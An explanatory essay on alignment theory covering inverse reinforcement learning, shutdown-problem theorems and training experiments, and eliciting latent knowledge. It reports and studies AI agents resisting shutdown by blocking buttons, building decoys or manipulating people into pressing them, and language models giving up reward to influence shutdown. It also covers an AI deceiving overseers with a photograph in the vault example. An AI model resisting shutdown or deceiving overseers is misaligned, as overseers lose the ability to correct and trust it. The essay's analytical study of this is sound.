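Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation. A machine then learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns a high total score. IRL instead starts from the policy of a person or an animal and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

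IRL has modest uses, such as helping a robot copy a skilled driver, and for these the inferred reward only has to make the copying work. The alignment proposal is more demanding. An AI would watch what people do, infer what they value and pursue those values for them, so nobody would have to write the values down. The broadest version is *ambitious value learning*, in which the inferred values have to be good enough for a very capable AI to act on without supervision. (Assistance games, in which the AI keeps learning a person's reward while it helps, are a close relative.)

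An AI that infers what a person wants can do better than one that imitates her. A poor chess player usually wants to win, and an AI that infers this can find better moves than hers, while an AI that copies her will repeat her mistakes. But to infer her goals, the AI has to distinguish them from her mistakes, and people make mistakes in systematic ways.

### Four explanations of the same meals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward *R* for what she wants and a *planner* *p* that turns *R* into actions. The planner includes all her skill, forgetfulness and bias. Her policy is π = *p*(*R*). The AI sees only π and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

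Suppose Anna can choose fruit or cake at lunch and again at night. She always has fruit at lunch and cake at night. At least four pairs of planner and reward fit these choices:

| Pair | Reward | Planner | What an AI pursuing that reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Fruit at lunch and cake at night score 1; the alternatives score 0 | Picks the highest score | Fruit, then cake |
| Anti-rational | Fruit at lunch and cake at night score −1; the alternatives score 0 | Picks the lowest score | Cake, then fruit |
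| Indifferent | Everything scores 0 | Always picks fruit at lunch and cake at night, whatever the scores | Anything |
| Her friends' view | Fruit scores 1 at both meals; cake scores 0 | Picks the highest score at lunch, gives in to cake when tired | Fruit, then fruit |

The rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs come from a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, who call all three degenerate. Under the rational pair, for example, whatever Anna does is exactly what she wants, so she can never make a mistake. Only her friends think she gets some things right and others wrong.

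More observation doesn't remove the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the AI already knows what Anna would do in every situation. Other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. For instance, doubling every score in a reward function changes no choices, but this is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Researchers can also learn more about a person's reward by watching her in many different environments if she plans perfectly, but this may not be enough if they don't know how well she plans.

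Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

The AI also can't guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious policy. Suppose that under some reward function the best possible policy scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the AI's cautious policy scores 60, so it loses 40 compared with the best. The opposite reward function also fits Anna's behaviour, and under that one the best possible score is 0 and the AI scores −60, so it loses 60. Whichever policy it picks, it loses at least 50 under one of the two. The general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues, is that for every policy there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the maximum possible.

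### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Machine learning has many such results, called "no free lunch" theorems, and researchers usually get round them by preferring simple explanations. The obvious remedy here is to choose the simplest pair that fits Anna's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument goes like this:

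1. Take the simplest pair that fits Anna's behaviour, whatever it is. Suppose its program is a million bits long.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The program now outputs Anna's policy.
3. Add an instruction to build a planner that always follows this policy, and attach a reward of zero. If the additions take 200 bits, the result is a program for the indifferent pair that is 1,000,200 bits long.

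So the indifferent pair is always almost as simple as the simplest pair, and similar additions produce the rational and anti-rational ones.

Simplicity also can't distinguish what Anna wants from the exact opposite. If we change her friends' view of her so that she hates fruit and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel out. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program hardly gets longer.

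The result depends on the programming language, since someone could rig a language so that the right pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which the additions above are short, though they leave how short to intuition. The assumption seems harmless, because anyone who could rig the language that way would already know the right pair.

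A bigger gap is that they prove only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, and conjecture that the right pair is more complicated. They support the conjecture with the messiness of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify many effects like this. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the right pair seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

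These arguments for the conjecture are weak. The right pair may be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate Anna's behaviour, which is very complicated too. Similar reasoning would also cast doubt on physicists' use of simplicity to find laws, which few people reject. Someone could propose that the universe started empty and has a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. A program for this list would be only slightly longer than a program for the real laws and starting conditions.

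However, physicists can predict the same events from either version. An AI that serves Anna needs to know how to separate her reward from her planner, because it will pursue the reward and correct for the planner. The argument about minus signs also doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well wouldn't rule out degenerate pairs. Nor would requiring the planner and reward to be equally complicated, because a pair that matches the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the rational pair in the other half can meet that requirement.

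### What has to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs assumptions about what people want, or how rationally they pursue it, that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They describe their result as "no reason for despair", and don't claim that such assumptions are unavailable.

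People evidently have such assumptions already. Anna's friends see the same meals as the AI, and they agree that she has a weakness for cake. The theorem applies to people too, so her friends must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

Another source of information is how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. If she wants his money, she may be calling because her cards will probably win. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may be calling because his confidence suggests that she will lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, but either could lead to the same call. Anyone who could look inside her head and see whether she was thinking about the cards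 or about Bob's confidence would know which reward she had, but they would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards.

A simple assumption, such as "people don't always choose what they like least", rules out the anti-rational pair. But it still allows Anna to be anti-rational only on Tuesdays, and excluding that takes another rule. The assumptions have to capture what people mean by a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann knew of no explicit theory that did.

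### How wrong the assumptions can be

In practice, IRL researchers have always assumed a *behavioural model*, which describes how people choose. The simplest model is that people choose perfectly. A popular alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that people choose better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and β controls how reliably she chooses well. Neither model describes real people accurately, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong model causes in the inferred reward.

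Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that assuming people choose perfectly gives no guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. Boltzmann rationality is a more robust assumption when the goal is only to find out which policies would be best for a person. It then works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and every other action at least occasionally, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. If the goal is to rank all policies from best to worst, the assumption can be wrong only about the value of β.

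Neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate γ, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in γ would do only a little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that there is no such guarantee.

To see why, imagine a rule that gives Anna 990 points for entering the garden shed and takes away 1,000 points when she leaves one step later. If γ is 0.99, a visit is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, and the rule has no effect on what she does. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 could therefore add the shed rule to whatever reward it has inferred, and the result would fit her behaviour just as well. But if her real γ is 0.98, a visit is worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10. If nothing else in her life is worth more than a point or two, an AI that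 pursued this reward using her real γ would have her go in and out of the shed all day. A smaller error in γ doesn't remove the problem, because the shed rule could involve millions of points.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They show that any error, however small, in the discount factor γ or in the model of how actions change the world makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. At that distance, the two are almost unrelated. For Boltzmann rationality, even a tiny error in the observed behaviour makes it impossible to guarantee any distance below the maximum.

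All these negative results are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate, who describe their approach as "essentially a worst-case analysis", call a model robust only if the inferred reward is close to the true one for every reward function under consideration, so a single oddity like the shed rule is enough to make it fail. Their positive result about β is stronger, because it holds for every reward function. They also suggest avoiding some of the negative results by restricting the reward functions that the algorithm may consider, since an algorithm that never considers shed rules can't infer one. But it is difficult to make sure that the restricted set still includes Anna's real values.

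Experiments give a better idea of typical cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work from 2021 in which Chan and colleagues tried IRL with many models of behaviour from psychology. They found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model more accurate could reduce them. We would expect this result if the idea failed for practical reasons rather than in principle. But better models are hard to get. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data and concluded that this approach has significant practical challenges.

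### Whether language models supply the assumptions

Large language models are trained on large amounts of text in which people complain about their own habits, excuse their friends and argue about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that shared judgements like these depend on normative assumptions. A model that learns to continue such text has to reproduce many of the judgements, so it may learn the assumptions without anyone stating them explicitly.

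This would not contradict the theorem, because writing is behaviour too. If Anna writes "I wish I hadn't eaten the cake", an AI that assumes nothing about her has only learned about one more action, and all the degenerate pairs can fit it. The AI can learn what she wants from this sentence only if it assumes that people mostly mean what they say and know something about themselves. Developers make that assumption, which seems a good one, when they treat a model's answers as information about human values.

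Somebody also has to decide which assumptions to use, because a model trained on everyone's writing learns many sets of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, was already on the way to adequately solving what he called the value identification problem, which is to specify a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, who had long described the problem as hard. Barnett pointed out that anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and will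 usually get a sensible answer. An AI that merely understood human values would be less useful, since it might lie about them or keep quiet.

According to Barnett, MIRI replies that it always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is getting the AI to care about them. Barnett accepts that this part is unsolved, but claims that MIRI's researchers used to think both parts were hard. Nate Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first problem Soares pointed out was that Mickey had left out most of what he cared about.

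Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about finding out what people want. An AI could know this perfectly and still not care, like a good con artist who knows exactly what his victims value. So MIRI's reply is a good reason not to call alignment solved, but it doesn't show that value learning still lacks the input it was missing.

A more relevant worry is whether a model's judgements are good enough for another AI to optimise. Barnett thinks that the judgement of an ordinary person is a high enough standard. That may be true for ordinary requests. But suppose a model wrongly rates one plan in a million as superb. A person who asks about a dozen plans will almost certainly never come across such a mistake. An AI that compares ten million plans and carries out the one with the highest rating will find about ten of them, and may well choose one. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils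 of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, put the general problem in their subtitle: "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". (Regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy.)

GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions are only indirect evidence, because most such questions don't require it to separate a person's goals from their mistakes. A direct test would use people whose goals the researchers know, such as players told to pursue a particular goal in a game under time pressure. The researchers would show the model only the players' moves and ask it to name the goal. They would then check whether another AI optimising for the goal the model named helped the players.

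Even if an AI knew what Anna wants, it would still be unclear how it should treat her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI that maximises an irrational person's reward does best by taking control away from her. For example, if it knows that Anna really wants fruit at night, it will lock up the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

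### Which part of the failure was principled

Inferring values from behaviour fails in principle when the only other thing to go on is a preference for simple explanations. More data or faster computers would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows the behaviour perfectly and has unlimited computation to find the simplest pair of planner and reward function.

The rest of the failure looks contingent because, in Dardashti's terms, researchers can keep the goal and drop the assumption that behaviour is the only input. Skalse and Abate show that, in the worst case, a small error in the added assumptions can ruin the result. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a guarantee, but they don't show that small errors usually have this effect.

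A theorem like this should be judged by what extra input it shows to be necessary and whether that input now exists. For value learning, the input is a good enough account of what counts as a mistake. In 2017 people could apply such an account to each other but couldn't give it to a machine. Language models now provide a rough version that works for many everyday requests. It is much less clear that this version is accurate enough for ambitious value learning, where a very capable AI would search for whatever scores highest and nobody would check the result.

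## Theorems about agents that accept being shut down

People will want to be able to switch off an AI that may have learned the wrong values. But a capable agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so it has a reason to disable the switch or talk people out of using it. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that does useful work, shuts down when someone presses a button, and neither prevents nor provokes the press. An agent that aims to be off but can't reach the button, for example, could provoke the press by deliberately doing damage.

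### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010), who later co-wrote the theorem about Anna's meals, imagined a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. He pointed out that a very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the guard first, so he suggested making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tested this idea against five requirements:

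1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose a robot that runs a building site scores 10 points for a normal day and 2 for shutting down, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 6 points. If it blocks the button, which takes one point's worth of effort, it gets 9. Raising the score for shutting down to 20 makes it provoke a press instead. At 10, it gains nothing from either blocking the button or provoking a press, but the score needed to achieve this changes with the robot's prospects. If it wins a contract worth 50 points a day, it has a reason to block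 the button again.

Utility indifference keeps adjusting the number. If *U*_N is the score for normal work and *U*_S the score for shutting down properly, an agent that takes action *a* and then observes a press receives *U*_S plus a correction:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*].

The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the score it expects for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press.

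They also proved that it fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the robot writes the software for the site's diggers. Making the diggers stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work and lowers the day's score from 10 to 9.9. Without this feature, they would keep digging after a press, which *U*_S penalises by 1,000 points. The robot leaves the feature out anyway, because the correction adds back the 1,000 points, so the robot only compares 10 with 9.9. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but according to Soares and colleagues it still makes agents act on false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

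The second failure involves a coin that gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. A more capable agent without access to the button could commit to behaving destructively whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down.

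These proofs are about one formula and don't show that the five requirements contradict each other. Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause instead of conditioning on the absence of a press. The digger problem looked harder to them because the refund is central to the method. They also saw a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements, since nobody had said how much normal work an agent should sacrifice to keep shutdown working. They wrote that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of the two scores would work, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

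### Thornley's three theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) asked which assumptions about an agent are enough to make shutdown a problem. His theorems cover more kinds of agent than the work of Soares and colleagues, who considered only agents that maximise an expected score. Thornley uses "prefers" to mean "reliably chooses", regardless of the agent's internal workings.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change the chance of a press and nothing else that matters later. The theorem has six premises:

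- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would do next, and judges its present options accordingly.
- It doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
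- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and its shutdown button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 10 per cent chance if the agent interferes. If the agent prefers to stay on, interfering raises its chance of staying on from 50 to 90 per cent, so by the last premise it will interfere. If it prefers to be off, it will try to get the button pressed.

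An agent with no preference about the button would escape this theorem, but the second theorem shows that such an agent is hard to build. It keeps the premises about other options and transitivity and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, anything it prefers to A it must also prefer to B. Thornley imagines that the fact-finder can discover 0 to 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and that it prefers more facts in either case. There are 36 ways to pair an early-shutdown outcome with a late one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

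The third theorem shows that a patient enough agent will give up some of what it values to interfere with the shutdown button. It again assumes completeness, transitivity and independence from other options. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the button is pressed, and that it is willing to give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder prefers discovering 101 facts at step two to discovering 50 at step one and, after finding 50 facts, doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or runs for one more step and finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts if this prevents a shutdown at step two and lets it find the 101. More patient agents will give up more, and agents with no patience aren't very useful.

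Thornley concluded that we can be sure an agent won't interfere only if we are sure that it violates at least one premise. He looked for a premise that developers could feasibly remove and whose removal would help, but found no clear case. The obvious candidate is the premise that the agent doesn't mind interfering. Trainers could punish an agent for blocking the button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they punished, and later build a decoy button or mislead people with bad arguments. Its aversion to interfering might also be too weak to stop it when it has enough to gain.

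The theorems establish less about how bad the interference would be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether Thornley's argument supports the claim that the difficulty of shutting AI down is catastrophic. The first theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by interfering, and the agent in the third gives up some facts. Whether a real agent would cause a disaster depends on what means of interfering it has and what it would lose by using them, which the theorems don't settle.

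### Dropping completeness

Thornley later dropped the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. Many people have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea usually still can't choose after a travel agent adds a free sandwich to the mountain trip, whereas if she were exactly indifferent, she would now choose the mountains.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such a fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four when both runs were the same length, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs, meaning it would choose at random.

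This sounds as if the agent would toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that an agent in the real world never chooses a length directly, because it is always uncertain when shutdown will come. Under further conditions that they expect advanced agents to meet, the lack of preference leads to a rule called Neutrality+. The agent works out its expected score *u* for each possible length *l* and maximises the plain sum

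Σ *u*(option | *l*),

which ignores how probable each length is. The rule applies when the options leave the same lengths possible.

Suppose the building robot expects 2 points if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, and the two are equally likely. Blocking the button would cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10 per cent but lose the robot one point in either case. An ordinary maximiser compares 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 with 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, and blocks the button. Under Neutrality+, the robot compares the unweighted sums, 2 + 10 = 12 and 1 + 9 = 10, and does not block the button.

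### Training for it

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues let them play the same small game many times and cut the reward for repeating a run length. An agent that collects a coin of value *c* in game number *i* receives

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *N* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available and *m* is the most it could have collected at this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has already played two short games gets its reward multiplied by 0.9 for a third short game and by about 1.11 for a long one. It can't remember earlier games, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

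Their 2024 experiments used nine gridworlds, small boards divided into squares. In the main one, the game ends after four moves, but stepping on a button adds four more. The most an agent can collect is a coin worth 2 in a short game and a coin worth 3 in a long one. *Usefulness* is the fraction the agent collects of the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the choice of length, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of choosing each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and needed few more games than agents given an ordinary reward. But they used lookup tables, so they couldn't apply what they learned to a new board.

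In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms on 976 boards, then tested them on 200 boards they had not seen, to see whether the training carries over. The networks scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. An agent that picks one of two lengths about 79 per cent of the time scores 0.75 on neutrality. The networks were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting. A language model that chose among five written options scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality.

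A revised version of the paper includes a harder test, in which two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Cullen and colleagues found that the training cut the average probability of doing so by about half. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to about zero. These results are encouraging because the training didn't include this situation. Still, a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and the trained models did so about a quarter of the time.

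### Would incomplete preferences last?

One worry is that if developers later train the agent with an ordinary reward, it will learn to prefer long games, which usually offer more reward. They would have to keep the special reward throughout training or return to it at the end. They would also have to keep the agent from telling the games apart. If it finds a way to leave itself notes, it can alternate between short and long games and earn full reward without ever choosing at random.

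Another worry is that others can exploit an agent that has gaps in its preferences. The undecided holidaymaker might swap a mountain trip that includes a sandwich for a seaside trip, and then swap the seaside trip for the same mountain trip without the sandwich. She had no objection to either swap, but she has lost a sandwich. The standard reply is that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, which doesn't require her to rank the mountains against the sea in advance.

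An agent able to rewrite itself might still close the gaps. Neutrality+ provides a partial answer. Rewriting itself to prefer long runs would make long runs more likely, but the agent gives no weight to that, so it won't give up even a little to make the change. But if the rewritten version also worked faster at every length, the agent would adopt it. So this answer works only if closing the gaps brings no other benefit, which is hard to know about a system that doesn't exist yet.

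*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but it starts from assistance games and treats shutdown as a special case of them.

### Does the obstacle come back?

When someone avoids a theorem by dropping one of its assumptions, we should ask whether the problem is gone or has come back in another form. A simple way to find out is to test the new design on the cases where earlier designs failed.

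Neutrality+ does better on the diggers. If diggers that keep running after a shutdown count against the score for short runs, nothing offsets the penalty, and the robot will give up 0.1 points to make them stop. Neutrality+ does less well if the robot can save a minute by cutting through the button's cable. Cutting it raises the score at both lengths, and the robot gives no weight to the lower chance of early shutdown. So the argument also has to assume that interfering always lowers the agent's score. Thornley's goal is also easier than that of Soares and colleagues, since he doesn't require an agent to repair the button or to keep shutdown working as it builds other agents.

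The coin problem seems to return. Suppose people press the button 20 per cent of the time, and the coin pays out only if the agent is still running. If the agent only watches, it expects 0 in a short run and 5 in a long one. If it builds the arm, long runs happen only after heads, so it expects 0 in a short run and 10 in a long one. Taken literally, Neutrality+ makes it build the arm. Soares and colleagues suggested reasoning about causes as a remedy, and that might work here too.

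Other ways around the theorems have had similar histories. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) drop the third requirement and give the agent the goal of shutting down, so that an AI that escapes control switches itself off. The old objection is that such an agent may manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this is not very serious, while Thornley and colleagues list it among the proposal's downsides.

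*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption that the agent is sure of its goal. An agent that knows it may be wrong has a reason to let a person decide whether to switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this reason can fail if each side knows something the other doesn't. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows only which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The right code earns 3 points on version 1 and 5 on version 2. Version 1 code on version 2 loses 1 point, and version 2 code on version 1 crashes the computer and loses 5.

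If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only if she has version 2, and the average is 1 point. If it asks about version 2 code but runs version 1 code without asking, the average is 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the user on version 1 code, even though she is rational and wants exactly what the assistant wants. But if the assistant could tell her which code it had, always asking would average 2. In this example the obstacle is contingent, because it returns only when the assistant can't pass on that fact.

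*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps completeness and drops Thornley's premise that the agent doesn't mind interfering. Nayebi's agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. Their weights are so unequal that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. For instance, the task might be worth at most 1 point and deference 1,000. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything, and extends the result to longer interactions, where he bounds the chance of failure.

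Nayebi's weights settle how much work the agent should sacrifice for shutdown, which Soares and colleagues had left open. But Soares and colleagues had warned against having an agent protect shutdown "at all costs", because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The weights also deal with Thornley's worry that a trained aversion to interfering might be too weak, but not his worry that it might be too narrow. Developers still have to train a score that detects every way of interfering, including the decoy button. The proof allows for some error in the learned scores, but it doesn't show whether the error is small enough in situations developers never tested. The remaining problem is therefore one of learning rather than incentives, and better training and testing could reduce it.

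### Do the theorems apply to language models?

A language model may satisfy none of Thornley's premises. It might choose A over B, then choose B once someone adds a third option or words the question differently. In that case the theorems don't predict what it will do.

That isn't reassuring, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an agent to interfere with its shutdown. A model might block a shutdown script because its training rewarded finishing tasks, even if it has no consistent preference about staying on. Cullen and colleagues cite several recent experiments in which frontier models resisted shutdown in toy settings.

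*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to a related theorem by Turner and colleagues, which implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown under most goals. Knowing how an agent would act under most variants of its goal doesn't tell us much about how it will actually act. A language model's behaviour depends on which goals and habits its training produced.

The theorems may fit later models better. Developers increasingly train models on long tasks, which rewards caring about small differences in results and giving up something now for more later. These qualities cause the trouble in Thornley's second and third theorems. Researchers could check for this change by offering a model the same pair of options with and without a third, looking for cycles in its choices, and measuring how much of its task it gives up to delay a shutdown. They could repeat the tests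 after each round of training on long tasks.

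## Worst-case counterexamples and trials with human participants

Researchers have also given up on proposals that no theorem rules out. They dropped some because nobody could answer a worst-case counterexample, and others because trials in which people acted out the proposal went badly. Either way, we need to find out whether the failure is typical or merely possible, and whether it came from relying on slow and expensive human workers.

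### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owners can't follow what the AI does with them. A part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then carries out the actions whose forecast video the owners would like best.

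Suppose one plan stops a thief at the door, and another lets him take the diamond but puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would show a diamond on its pedestal in both cases, so the owners would rate the two plans equally.

The predictor must have taken the photograph into account to forecast the video. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report facts like this one. The obvious approach is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal workings. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they fully understand, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope the reporter stays honest in harder cases.

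Two different reporters would each get all of, say, 10,000 easy training cases right. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has inferred. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. But when there is a photograph in front of the camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, and the human simulator says it is still there. If the people who labelled the easy cases got 20 of them wrong, the human simulator would score higher in training because it would copy their mistakes.

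### The builder and the breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which that method could produce a bad reporter. The builder may argue that the situation is inconsistent or implausible. If that argument fails, the builder has to propose a different method.

The builder's first improvement is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an onlooker checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the onlooker therefore gets the answer wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. This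 reporter fits the labels but still misses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Next, the builder has AI assistants teach people the missing science. The breaker objects that this may take too much computation. Training adjusts a neural network automatically until it predicts well, and explaining everything the network has learned in terms people understand might take far more than the training did.

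The builder then proposes *imitative generalization*, which searches directly for the picture of the world that would best help people predict the videos. But that picture might not include ideas like "diamond" or "thief", and then people couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond was safe.

The objection that the method takes too much computation concerns only competitiveness. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train an AI. Faster chips wouldn't meet this objection, because they would speed up training of the unsafe version too. A law requiring every developer to use the method might meet it.

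### Discarding an idea because of a story

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano explained that he rules out a training algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He counts a story as plausible if it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the real world.

He worked this way because it is usually quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and because he could use simple, extreme cases that are easy to reason about. He also thought an algorithm that survived would have a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like. Christiano and his co-authors on ELK also worried that a method that depends on people catching an AI's tricks may stop working soon after the AI becomes too capable for them, with little warning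 and no time to develop another.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this treatment at 25 to 50 per cent. He also thought there might be a 50 per cent chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter.

The standard is very strict. For the diamond example, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of facts linked by probabilities. They accept that a real network would be much messier, but they still require the training method to work if the predictor happens to reason this way, "regardless of how likely that is".

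Christiano himself raised the objection that training may never produce such a predictor. He replied that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble simple reasoning, and that he hadn't seen any alignment method that works because a model is complicated. He therefore doubts that a method that fails for simple models will work for complicated ones.

He does drop stories that turn out to be impossible. In one story about imitative generalization, an AI made predictions by simulating the world's atoms. He realised that no AI could do this, since the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a less detailed simulation seemed to cause the same problem, so he kept the objection.

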